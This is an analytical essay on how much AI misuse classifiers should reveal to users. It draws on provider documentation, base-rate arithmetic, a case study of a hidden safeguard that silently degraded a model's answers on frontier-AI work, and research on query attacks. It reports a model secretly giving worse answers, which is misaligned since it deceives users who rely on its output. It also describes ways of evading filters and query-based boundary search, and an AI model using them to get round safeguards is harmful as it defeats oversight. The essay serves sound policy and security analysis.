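# Whether AI misuse classifiers should reveal their triggers: lessons from tipping-off law, bank fraud controls and query attacks

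## What a misuse classifier can reveal, and to whom

A misuse classifier is a model that scores an AI system's requests or answers for signs of prohibited use and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. The companies that offer large AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, run such classifiers alongside them. The classifiers screen for help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, as well as hate speech, sexual content and other material that the provider prohibits. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would be simpler, but in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind consider current training techniques too easy to get around. The company has therefore added classifiers to its Gemini models.

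Any provider that runs a misuse classifier must decide how much to reveal about it. A user whose legitimate request triggered the classifier needs to know that it did, and preferably why, to rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere. An attacker can use the same information to test rewordings until one passes. Banks and card companies have faced this choice for much longer than AI companies, and in some fields the law has made it for them.

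### Scores, thresholds and errors

The classifier that Kramár and colleagues describe is a small model called a probe. It converts the numbers that the main model computes internally while processing a prompt into a single score. If the score is above the threshold, the provider can step in before the main model answers. A probe adds very little computation because the main model has already done most of it. Checking every request with a second large model could double the computation, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a compromise in which low scores pass, high scores count as misuse, and a large model classifies the cases in between. With about 8% of requests going to the large model, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the large model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

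Every misuse classifier makes both false positives, where it flags a legitimate request, and false negatives, where it lets a harmful one through. Lowering the threshold for flagging a request reduces false negatives but increases false positives. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) reports this trade-off for a probe built at Reflection AI. On a set of single cybersecurity requests, a high threshold caught 67.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 2% of the benign ones. A lower threshold caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%.

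Computer security students and companies' own security staff will trigger false positives far more often than other people do. When Kramár and colleagues used a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the classifier, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of legitimate security questions, such as a request to explain how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The calibration did little to protect people asking such questions. In choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. They wanted almost never to disturb the general public and accepted that legitimate security questions would sometimes be flagged.

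### What the provider does with a flag

The score itself changes nothing for the user. The provider chooses the action, and the possible actions differ in how visible they are.

The simplest action a provider can take is a block, which withholds the answer. It can instead use a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model, or degrade the answer silently, deliberately giving a flagged user a worse answer without telling them. It can also let the answer through, log the event and watch for a pattern. The most severe actions are banning the account and reporting to the police.

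Providers combine these. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. For a single user under suspicion, OpenAI may hold back the start of an answer while it runs further checks. Microsoft lets its customers make part of the choice. On its Azure cloud service, a company that builds on an AI model can set a filter to label content and let it pass ("annotate") or to label and block it ("annotate and block").

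### Four things to disclose

A provider can tell a user four things: what the general rule is, that the classifier fired, why it fired, and how this affects the user's account. It can disclose any of these and withhold the others.

Anyone can read the general rule before sending a request. Azure's default filters act on hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm from "medium" severity upwards, and Microsoft publishes a definition and a sample sentence for each level. Anthropic has disclosed something closer to the actual triggers. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for an older model, explains that encoded text, hexadecimal strings and long, intricate instructions can set off the company's weapons filters by mistake. OpenAI discloses less of its rule on hacking. Its *Cybersecurity checks* states that a customer may temporarily lose access once suspicious activity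 exceeds "defined thresholds", but does not give the thresholds.

Telling a user that a classifier fired reveals less than the user may think. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about extra checks does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. The notice shows only what an automated system did, and OpenAI has made no finding about the user at that point.

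People who contest a decision ask for the reason behind it. One user of OpenAI's coding tool described not being given one in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on the company's developer forum. After a warning for cyber abuse, the user appealed and explained the project in full. The reply identified neither the prompt that caused the warning nor the part of the policy that applied, and the user did not know what to avoid in future. This is one person's version of events, without OpenAI's side, but it shows how someone can know that a classifier fired and that their account is at risk, and still have no practical way to resolve the problem.

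Risky-looking requests can affect how later requests from the same account are handled, which is easy to overlook. In June 2026 OpenAI explained on its help page that a high volume of such requests about hacking or biology could lead to temporary checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject. By July OpenAI had removed that explanation. Users whose harmless questions were being answered slowly could no longer learn from the page that their earlier questions might be the cause.

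### Levels of detail

Providers can give reasons in more or less detail. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI document what their programming interfaces return to developers, and together these interfaces cover most of that range. Google has separate documentation for its business cloud, *Safety and content filters*, and for the Gemini API, which it offers to developers generally, *Safety settings*. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint that scores text or images sent by developers.

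| Level of detail | What comes back | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Impossible for a block, as explained below |
| Generic refusal | A notice without a reason | Google's business cloud: the codes "other" and "blocked reason unspecified" |
| Policy category | The kind of rule involved | Google's Gemini API: "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" or "blocklist" |
| Severity level | A grade within the category | Microsoft's Azure: safe, low, medium or high |
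| Numerical score | A number between 0 and 1 | OpenAI's moderation endpoint; Google's business cloud |
| Offending passage | The position of the text | Microsoft's Azure, only for a check unrelated to misuse |

Some categories reveal more than others. The Gemini API's most general code is "safety", and its message refers only to "harmful content". The code "jailbreak" reveals more. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, so a user who receives this code learns that the phrasing caused the block and that the subject may have been acceptable. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic adds a sentence of explanation to the category.

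Severity levels are more useful when the filter's threshold is published. A developer who knows that Azure's default filter starts at "medium" can tell that a text scored "medium" for violence must drop one level to pass. Azure can also return the level for content that passes, so the developer can confirm that a milder version scored "low".

Numerical scores make the steps much smaller. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score for each of thirteen categories, together with a yes-or-no flag. It does not return the cut-off at which the flag changes, and a developer in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, asked the company to add it so that others would not have to guess. Google's business cloud returns two scores for each category, one for the probability that the content is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Google says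 these scores are rounded to one decimal place, but in its own example of a blocked answer, "dangerous content" has a probability score of 0.95422274. With eight decimal places, a developer could see the effect of changing one word.

None of the three companies' interfaces identifies the passage that triggered a misuse classifier. Azure comes closest. Its check for statements that the source material does not support can return where the doubtful text starts and ends. Some misuse classifiers could technically provide this information. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it arrives, so they can mark exactly where in a request the score crosses the threshold.

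The amount of detail also depends on the subject. Azure grades hate and violence on four levels, but for attempts to manipulate the model it returns only whether it detected one and whether it filtered it. For suspected hacking, OpenAI's interface returns only the error code "cyber_policy". The companies thus give the most detail about content where an attacker who rewords a message to pass the filter gains little, such as a slightly milder insult. They may do this to frustrate attackers, but the reason may also be that some detectors produce only a yes or a no. One exception is OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which scores "illicit" content, a category that covers advice on committing crimes. OpenAI offers that endpoint to developers for enforcing their own rules and tells them to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

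### Who receives the information

Most of these details reach only the developer (the company or individual whose application passes requests to the model), who decides what to show the person who typed the request. The same Azure error can appear to that person as a full explanation or as "something went wrong".

Some information is meant only for the company between the AI provider and the end user. Microsoft gives its Azure customers a list of "potentially abusive" end users, each with an abuse score. The listed people are under suspicion because of a classifier run by a company other than the one they deal with, and nothing in the arrangement requires anyone to tell them. OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each end user so that it can act against one person without affecting the rest of the organisation. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that identifier,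 and the application receives an error on all that person's later requests to GPT-5. OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so even a full explanation would not give the end user a way to reverse the block.

Giving developers the details and end users a short notice is useful only if the provider has checked who the developers are. Anyone, including an attacker, can become a developer by opening an account with programming access. Without that check, sending the scores only to developers keeps them from the general public, most of whom are harmless, but not from the people most able to exploit them.

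### Why a block discloses itself

The table above lists silence without an example because a provider cannot block an answer without the user noticing that it is missing. When Google's filter stops a response, the field that should hold the answer comes back empty, whatever the error code. OpenAI's milder measure of holding back an answer during extra checks is also noticeable, because the user has to wait. A vague refusal can hide whether a classifier was involved, since models often decline requests without one, but the attacker still learns the main thing, which is that this wording failed.

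A provider that wants to conceal a flag therefore has two options. The first is to degrade the answer silently, so that the user takes it for the model's best effort. This deceives the attacker, but also every legitimate user flagged by mistake, who may then rely on a bad answer. OpenAI has ruled out one version of this. In its June help page, it promised not to switch models silently through the control that lets users retry with a faster model.

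The other option is to act later, as Microsoft does when it monitors Azure for abuse in addition to using visible filters. Classifiers label prompts and answers in the background, and a second system assesses how often harmful content occurs, how severe it is, and whether repeated jailbreak attempts suggest intent. Another AI model, or sometimes a Microsoft employee, then reviews the result. Once Microsoft has confirmed a pattern, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain. Because the email responds to a pattern of use, an attacker has trouble working out which wording caused it. But by then, any harmful answer that passed the visible filters has already reached the customer. Acting later also requires keeping records. OpenAI likewise acts on accumulated cybersecurity activity, but for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, it adds checks that can stop an individual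 request.

### Who the notices reach

Even when the classifier is good, most people who receive a notice have done nothing wrong, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 950 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

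| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,995 | 9,949,005 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 50,945 | 9,949,055 | 10,000,000 |

If every flag produces a notice, the provider sends 50,945 notices, and 49,995 of them, about 98%, go to innocent people. The error rates in the example are realistic. At its lower threshold, the Reflection AI probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions with AI agents and flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The result also depends on the assumed share of malicious requests, but with ten times as many, 84% of the notices would still go to innocent people. For even half the notices to be correct at the original share, the provider could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

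This is the best argument for disclosure. A provider that writes its notices with attackers in mind is tailoring them to 2% of requests. The share of people may differ, because one security researcher may trigger hundreds of false positives. Such repeated errors strengthen the case for explaining false positives.

Counting requests also obscures the opposite worry, that a few attackers send many queries and learn from each. The 1,000 malicious requests might come from ten people who send 100 each. On average, each person would receive 95 notices and get five requests through. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who learned nothing from the failures would still have a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. In practice, rewordings are not independent, because a classifier that catches one version will tend to catch its near copies. Blind repetition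 should therefore work less well than this calculation suggests, which makes information about why a version failed more valuable. Researchers have studied in detail how much an attacker can learn from a bare yes or no.

Advice meant for innocent users can also help attackers. Google's sample error message ends with "Please modify your input and retry." OpenAI suggests narrowing the request, concentrating on a defensive purpose and leaving out unnecessary details of how an attack works. A security engineer needs this advice, but an attacker can also follow it to make a request look defensive. OpenAI adds that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. That is true of the policy, but rewording can still change the classifier's score.

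## Claude Fable 5: a hidden safeguard made visible

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that silently degraded its answers to some requests. The company disclosed this in a technical document, faced widespread protest and ended the practice within about two days. When it apologised, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Later changes to the model offer some evidence on whether that explanation was sound.

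### Three visible safeguards and a hidden one

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of approved organisations the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In April the company had withheld an earlier model of this class from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic relied on classifiers to offer Fable 5 to everyone.

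In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three subjects these classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on the answers of another). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time. The company had set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests too. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

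Users with questions about biology fared much worse than that average, because Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice exam questions, and the classifiers blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of the 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small, and exam questions are not typical traffic, but a classifier that blocks high-school biology more often than virology is reacting far more to the subject than to the danger.

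The launch announcement did not mention a fourth safeguard. Anthropic described it in section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page report on the model's safety tests. It covered requests for help developing frontier large language models, the most advanced systems of the kind that power chatbots. The examples were building training pipelines and computing infrastructure, and designing the chips the models run on. According to the passage, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for these requests, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

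The card gave three example methods. Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model processes it. Steering vectors push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction by adjusting the numbers it computes internally. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model or adds a small trained part to it. Whichever method Anthropic used, the user would get an answer that appeared to come from Fable 5 with its full capabilities.

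Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A few customers would therefore be affected far more often than average. If those organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, roughly 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they sent ten times as many, the share would be about 3%.

Anthropic revised the *System Card* (2026) on 11 June, and the current version no longer contains this passage. Section 1.5 now describes a visible fallback for frontier AI development, like the one for the other three subjects. A changelog at the front records the replacement and the deletion of a footnote about the earlier safeguard. The footnote was in the section on a related danger, that the model might undermine research at other AI developers. The section on the model's welfare still refers to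 the first version of the safeguard, under a heading that uses the term "competitive use safeguards". Readers now depend on commentators who quoted section 1.5 for its original wording.

### Why Anthropic restricted this work, and why it hid the restriction

Anthropic imposed the restriction because it thought Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous systems faster, without matching safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibit using Claude to build competing models, but a contract does little against someone prepared to break it. After the protests, the company also cited national security. It wanted, for example, to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

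In a statement from ClaudeDevs, its account for developers, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. It argued that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target. Anthropic could therefore release the model quickly and flag very few legitimate requests by mistake.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which explains the company's cybersecurity classifiers, makes the link between probing and breadth easier to see. Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it calls this zone the safety margin. If a classifier blocked only clearly harmful requests, an attacker who found a wording that slipped just past it would get harmful help. With a margin, the same small evasion reaches only material that is probably harmless. But a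 wider margin also blocks more legitimate requests from innocent users. If attackers get no clear sign that they have crossed the boundary, the provider can set it closer to the requests it wants to stop. Anthropic did not use the term "safety margin" when it explained the hidden safeguard, but its argument about narrow targeting follows this logic.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks announcing each downgrade lets everyone test what does and does not trigger the classifier, so the provider has to compensate by flagging far more. He quotes users who described getting AI research past Fable 5 by inserting "for safety reasons" every few words, or by removing every mention of adversaries. He takes most of them to be joking or guessing, but points out that people with worse intentions can do the same in earnest.

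Anthropic had tested its visible cybersecurity safeguards against this kind of attack. An automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and it could restart or rewind whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. People outside the company also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of harmful behaviour. They found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Visible safeguards can evidently withstand a lot of probing, but Anthropic had to make them broad to achieve this, as its own explanation predicts.

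### The objections

Protests began within hours of the launch, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The critics objected to different things, and making the safeguard visible could satisfy only some of them.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, so notifying users does not address his concern. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. He proposed instead that the laboratory with the leading model should not use it for frontier work and that everyone else should have access to it.

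Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected mainly to the concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. But a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is, in Lambert's view, misaligned, meaning that it does not act as the people relying on it intend. Lambert asked why Anthropic had not built a classifier that visibly downgraded AI research requests as well, and argued that the company would not have released the model with such an unclear version of this safeguard if it really considered the safeguard essential. Lambert could no longer trust the best model available for building other models.

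Willison thought the justification seemed like science fiction, and that a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to protect its maker's goals was worse. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" lent weight to the claim that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic also had little goodwill to draw on. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year that the company had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

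Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's point about probing but gives more weight to the loss of trust. He compares Anthropic's plan to secretly degrade 0.03% of requests with a visible safeguard that triggers on 0.3%. The hidden version would disrupt more work if users suspected sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, and so worried about 3% of their requests. Out of 10 million requests, 3,000 answers would be degraded and 300,000 would be under suspicion, compared with 30,000 visible fallbacks. Mowshowitz assumed the 3% figure, and nobody measured it. Still, Anthropic's estimate left out the possible disruption to users whose answers are never degraded.

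Mowshowitz also points out, in Anthropic's defense, that every AI company trains its models to avoid some answers, and that users cannot see where this training has made a model less helpful. But such training affects everyone who asks the same question. The hidden safeguard weakened the answers to particular requests, so two people using what looked like the same model could receive help of different quality. Testing the model on ordinary tasks would not have revealed the difference.

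### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change on 10 June, the day after the launch. The company told reporters it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Developers using the model through the API would receive a reason with each refusal.

Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic also warned users that visible safeguards are easier to get around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

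### What users and developers see now

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes automatically to the latest Opus model, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. The programming interface blocks flagged requests by default. A developer can have another model answer instead, and the response then names that model and marks where it took over.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal normally includes one of five category codes and a one-sentence explanation. Some refusals fit no category and include neither. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output.

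| Code | What the request might do | Charge if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| "bio" | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Break another part of the usage policy | No |

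Developers may learn little more from the explanation than from the code. In the documentation's example, the explanation for the code "cyber" is that the request "could enable cyber harm". The developer learns which subject caused the refusal but not which words did. For "frontier_llm", the documentation bases the restriction on Anthropic's commercial terms and does not mention the danger of faster AI development, which was the system card's main reason. This will not reassure those who suspected a commercial motive, though Mowshowitz considers both motives legitimate.

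Anthropic comes close to naming triggers only for "reasoning_extraction". It explains that the usual causes are instructions to fill in a "thinking" or "scratchpad" section, or to give the reasoning word for word, and that these may be in a tool description the developer has forgotten about. It suggests asking for a short explanation or a summary of the evidence instead. If a reworded request still fails, the developer can contact support and quote the request's identification number. Anthropic can give this much help because the alternatives it suggests do not reveal what the classifier protects, but a biologist who needs help with a virus has no equally harmless alternative to request.

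After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation may also go straight to the substitute model for about an hour if the developer has set up fallback on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says it does this to avoid charging for attempts that would predictably fail. Those later answers lack the marker that shows a handover, because no classifier has refused anything in that turn, but the response still includes the name of the model that produced it. A developer who checks only for the marker could miss that the conversation is still running on a weaker model.

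Users can contest individual flags by running the "/feedback" command in Claude Code, clicking thumbs-down on the fallback in the Claude app, or submitting an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic says in its announcement that these reports help it tune the classifiers, but it does not promise that anyone will review the request, reply or change the outcome. This is weak recourse, but the fallback already gives most users an answer, so they have less at stake than someone who has lost an account.

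### Charging for refusals

The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic limits it to categories where, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives, and says the list may change. The limit is sensible because a provider that charged for every refusal would make innocent users pay for its classifier's mistakes.

The charge for refusals also has gaps as a deterrent. Someone probing the cybersecurity classifier pays nothing for a refusal that arrives before any output, and cybersecurity is the field where Anthropic expects many determined attackers. In the categories where Anthropic does charge for such refusals, short probes are cheap. The sample refusal in the documentation contains 412 input tokens. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refusal of that length would cost about 0.4 cents, and 1,000 of them about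 $4. An attacker who had to submit 100,000 tokens each time would pay $1 per refusal, or $1,000 for 1,000 attempts. Refusals also count against a customer's rate limits, which may hinder an attacker with short prompts more than the price does.

Because malicious requests are rare, even a few false positives can make up a large share of the refusals that Anthropic charges for. Anthropic said that the hidden version flagged 0.03% of requests. If the "frontier_llm" classifier flagged the same share and half of those flags were wrong, only 0.015% of all requests would be false positives. A customer would need to know what proportion of refusals are mistaken to judge whether the charge is fair.

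### Whether false positives fell

Anthropic had predicted that making the frontier AI safeguard visible would cause more false positives. That prediction became hard to check because on 12 June, two days after the company announced the change, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until 1 July.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested the technique and concluded that it elicited only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding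 and debugging. False positives therefore did rise in the summer, at least in cybersecurity, though not because of the frontier AI safeguard. This matches the process Anthropic had described, in which someone finds a gap and the company widens the classifier to close it, which also flags more legitimate requests.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which Anthropic published on 7 August 2026, reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's tests. Anthropic had consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. It then used those rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now usually reach Fable 5, but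 requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

Anthropic was able to make the biology safeguard much narrower while it remained visible. But the safeguard had initially blocked almost all biology, and the 85% figure covers all fallbacks, including correct ones. The narrowing also took two months, which fits the claim that robust, precise classifiers take time to build.

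Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but gives no figure. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

The improvement in cybersecurity is hard to judge for two reasons. The card compares Fable 5.1 with the launch in June, not with the stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced on 1 July. It also defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and it intends to block the harmless requests inside that margin. A programmer's harmless request there is a false positive in the ordinary sense, and in the sense used in Anthropic's August post on biology, but the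 card's figures apparently exclude it. False positives as the card defines them could therefore fall while the number of innocent users affected stayed the same or grew.

The definition may also explain why Anthropic charges for refusals in biology, even when the user is a legitimate virologist. Anthropic deliberately blocks professional virology as dual-use work, so it may not count those refusals as mistakes.

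Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and refers organisations with beneficial uses to expanded verification programmes. Verified access spares approved users some false positives, but it is not evidence that the classifier makes fewer of them.

The billing rule is the best evidence on the frontier AI safeguard itself. By September, Anthropic counted "frontier_llm" among the categories with low volumes of false positives. If the predicted rise in false positives happened, it had either subsided by then or been small from the start. Anthropic has not published the rates before and after the change that would show which.

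### What the reasoning can justify

Anthropic's main premise is that attackers learn from visible safeguards. This is a good reason to withhold details such as a score or the offending passage, and the current interface withholds them. A user who receives only a category may be annoyed, but still knows that Fable 5 did not answer.

To justify a disguised answer, Anthropic would also have to show that the disguise works. The people it wanted to stop build AI systems and are used to measuring results. They could run the code that Fable 5 wrote, compare it with the answer from Opus 4.8, or send the same request with its purpose removed. Once Anthropic had announced the practice in the system card, they had a reason to run these tests. Testing is slower and less certain than reading a notice, so the disguise would have delayed a capable opponent's discovery but not prevented it.

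The hidden safeguard would also have to do less total harm than a visible one to the people it affected by mistake. Suppose, as in Mowshowitz's comparison, that a visible safeguard produces ten times as many false positives. The hidden one is then better for legitimate users only if each of its mistakes does less than ten times as much harm. After a visible mistake, the user usually gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and can accept it, reject it or go to a competitor. A hidden mistake might leave an engineer with a faulty training pipeline, and days of expensive computing could pass before anyone looked for the fault there. That could easily be more than ten times as harmful, even without counting the users who only worry that they have been affected.

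Anthropic also could not easily have found out how many mistakes it was making, because it relies partly on users' reports to tune its classifiers, and users cannot report a flag they do not know about. Its claim that the hidden safeguard produced very few false positives may have been right, but the people best placed to contradict it had no way of knowing they had been flagged.

The severity of the danger does not explain the choice either. Anthropic used a visible fallback in biology, where it feared potentially catastrophic misuse, and disguised its answers only in frontier AI development, the one area where it admitted being unsure how serious the risk was. The difference was that Anthropic had no robust classifier ready for AI development and did not want to delay the launch. Lack of time might justify postponing a release, or starting with a visible safeguard that is too broad and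 narrowing it later, as Anthropic did in biology. A broad classifier for AI development would have frustrated many more machine-learning engineers for some weeks, but they would have known about it.

The argument for disguise would be stronger if Anthropic had already used other evidence to identify a customer as working for a hostile state. The risk of deceiving an innocent person would then be small, and an opponent who saw a notice would learn that the company was watching. The safeguard in Fable 5 acted on what a request appeared to be about and did not require such evidence, and a student building a small language model can ask much the same questions as a foreign laboratory.

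## Query attacks: what yes-or-no answers give away

A classifier that visibly blocks requests reveals whether it flagged each one, even if the provider explains nothing. Computer scientists use the term "oracle" for any system whose responses to an outsider's test inputs reveal information about a secret. Each test input is called a query. For a misuse classifier, the secret is the boundary between the requests it flags and those it lets through. Researchers have counted the queries that attackers need to find such boundaries in spam filters and image classifiers. Cryptographers faced the same problem in encrypted web connections and eventually solved it, in a way that AI providers can copy only in part.

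### The halving search

Suppose a machine rejects every parcel heavier than a secret limit between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. Someone who wants to know the limit tries a parcel of 500 kilograms. If the machine rejects it, the limit is below 500 and the next parcel weighs 250 kilograms. If the machine accepts it, the next parcel weighs 750. Each answer halves the range of possible limits. Ten queries narrow it to about a kilogram. Twenty narrow it to about a gram, because 20 halvings divide the range by 1,048,576.

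An attacker who gets k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities, so each answer provides at most one bit of information. It provides a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An attacker who expects a block with 95% probability learns only 0.29 bits on average from the result.

More detailed answers can carry more information. Azure's four severity levels carry at most two bits, and a score with eight decimal places carries at most about 27. An answer carries less if the recipient could have predicted it. An attacker who asks for malware and receives the code "cyber" already knew the subject, so they learn almost nothing except that the request was blocked. A history teacher who receives the same code for a question about wartime codebreaking learns what went wrong. A broad subject category therefore helps innocent users much more than attackers. Google's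 "jailbreak" code is an exception because it comments on the wording.

Unlike the parcel machine, which measures a single quantity, a real classifier uses many features at once. Its boundary is therefore a surface in many dimensions, and one halving search finds one point on it. The search also needs a gradual path from an input that passes to one that fails. A computer can create such a path between two images by blending them in any proportion. Two sentences have no obvious halfway point, so query counts from image research do not apply directly to language models.

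### Why scores leak more

For some simple classifiers, numerical scores give away everything. Logistic regression, a common method, multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. With features x, weights w and constant β:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Rearranging gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = w·x + β. The attacker chose x and received the score, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknowns w and β. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

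An imaginary spam filter that counts only the words "free" and "meeting" has three unknowns, so three test messages reveal the whole filter.

| Test message | Score | ln(score / (1 − score)) | What the sender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.119 | −2 | The constant is −2 |
| "free" once | 0.731 | 1 | "free" adds 3 |
| "meeting" once | 0.018 | −4 | "meeting" subtracts 2 |

If the filter blocks every message that scores above 0.5, the sender can now work out without another query that a message containing each word once will pass, because its total is −1 and its score is 0.27.

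In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method on models they had trained in their own accounts with Amazon's cloud service. One attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, cost about 7 cents, and produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the obvious remedy, returning only the predicted class, and found that it slowed the attacker considerably but did not make the models safe. For models with two classes, an attack that used only yes-or-no answers needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, removing the scores would have raised the cost of copying a model from about 0.4 cents to about 20 cents. A different method, which repeatedly retrained a copy on the inputs it classified least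 confidently, needed 827 queries on average to match the original on more than 99% of inputs. For models with more than two classes, they needed 26,000 queries on average without scores, about 100 times as many as with them.

These factors apply to small models whose inputs the attacker sets directly. A probe like Google DeepMind's weighs numbers inside a large language model. Users can't see or choose those numbers, so they can't write down the equations. But a user who gets a precise score, rather than just a refusal, can still tell whether one blocked version of a prompt came closer to passing than another.

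### Spam filters and images

An attacker rarely needs a copy of the whole classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries a spammer needs to get one message past a spam filter while changing as few words as possible. In their scenario, the spammer sends test emails to an account behind the filter and sees which ones arrive.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. Their simulated spammer started with one blocked message and one that passed, and treated the differences between them as changes to the blocked message. It dropped a change, or replaced two changes with one, whenever the result still passed. Lowd and Meek proved that, against filters that add up word weights, this procedure never makes more than twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass. In the experiments it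 never made more than 1.5 times the minimum.

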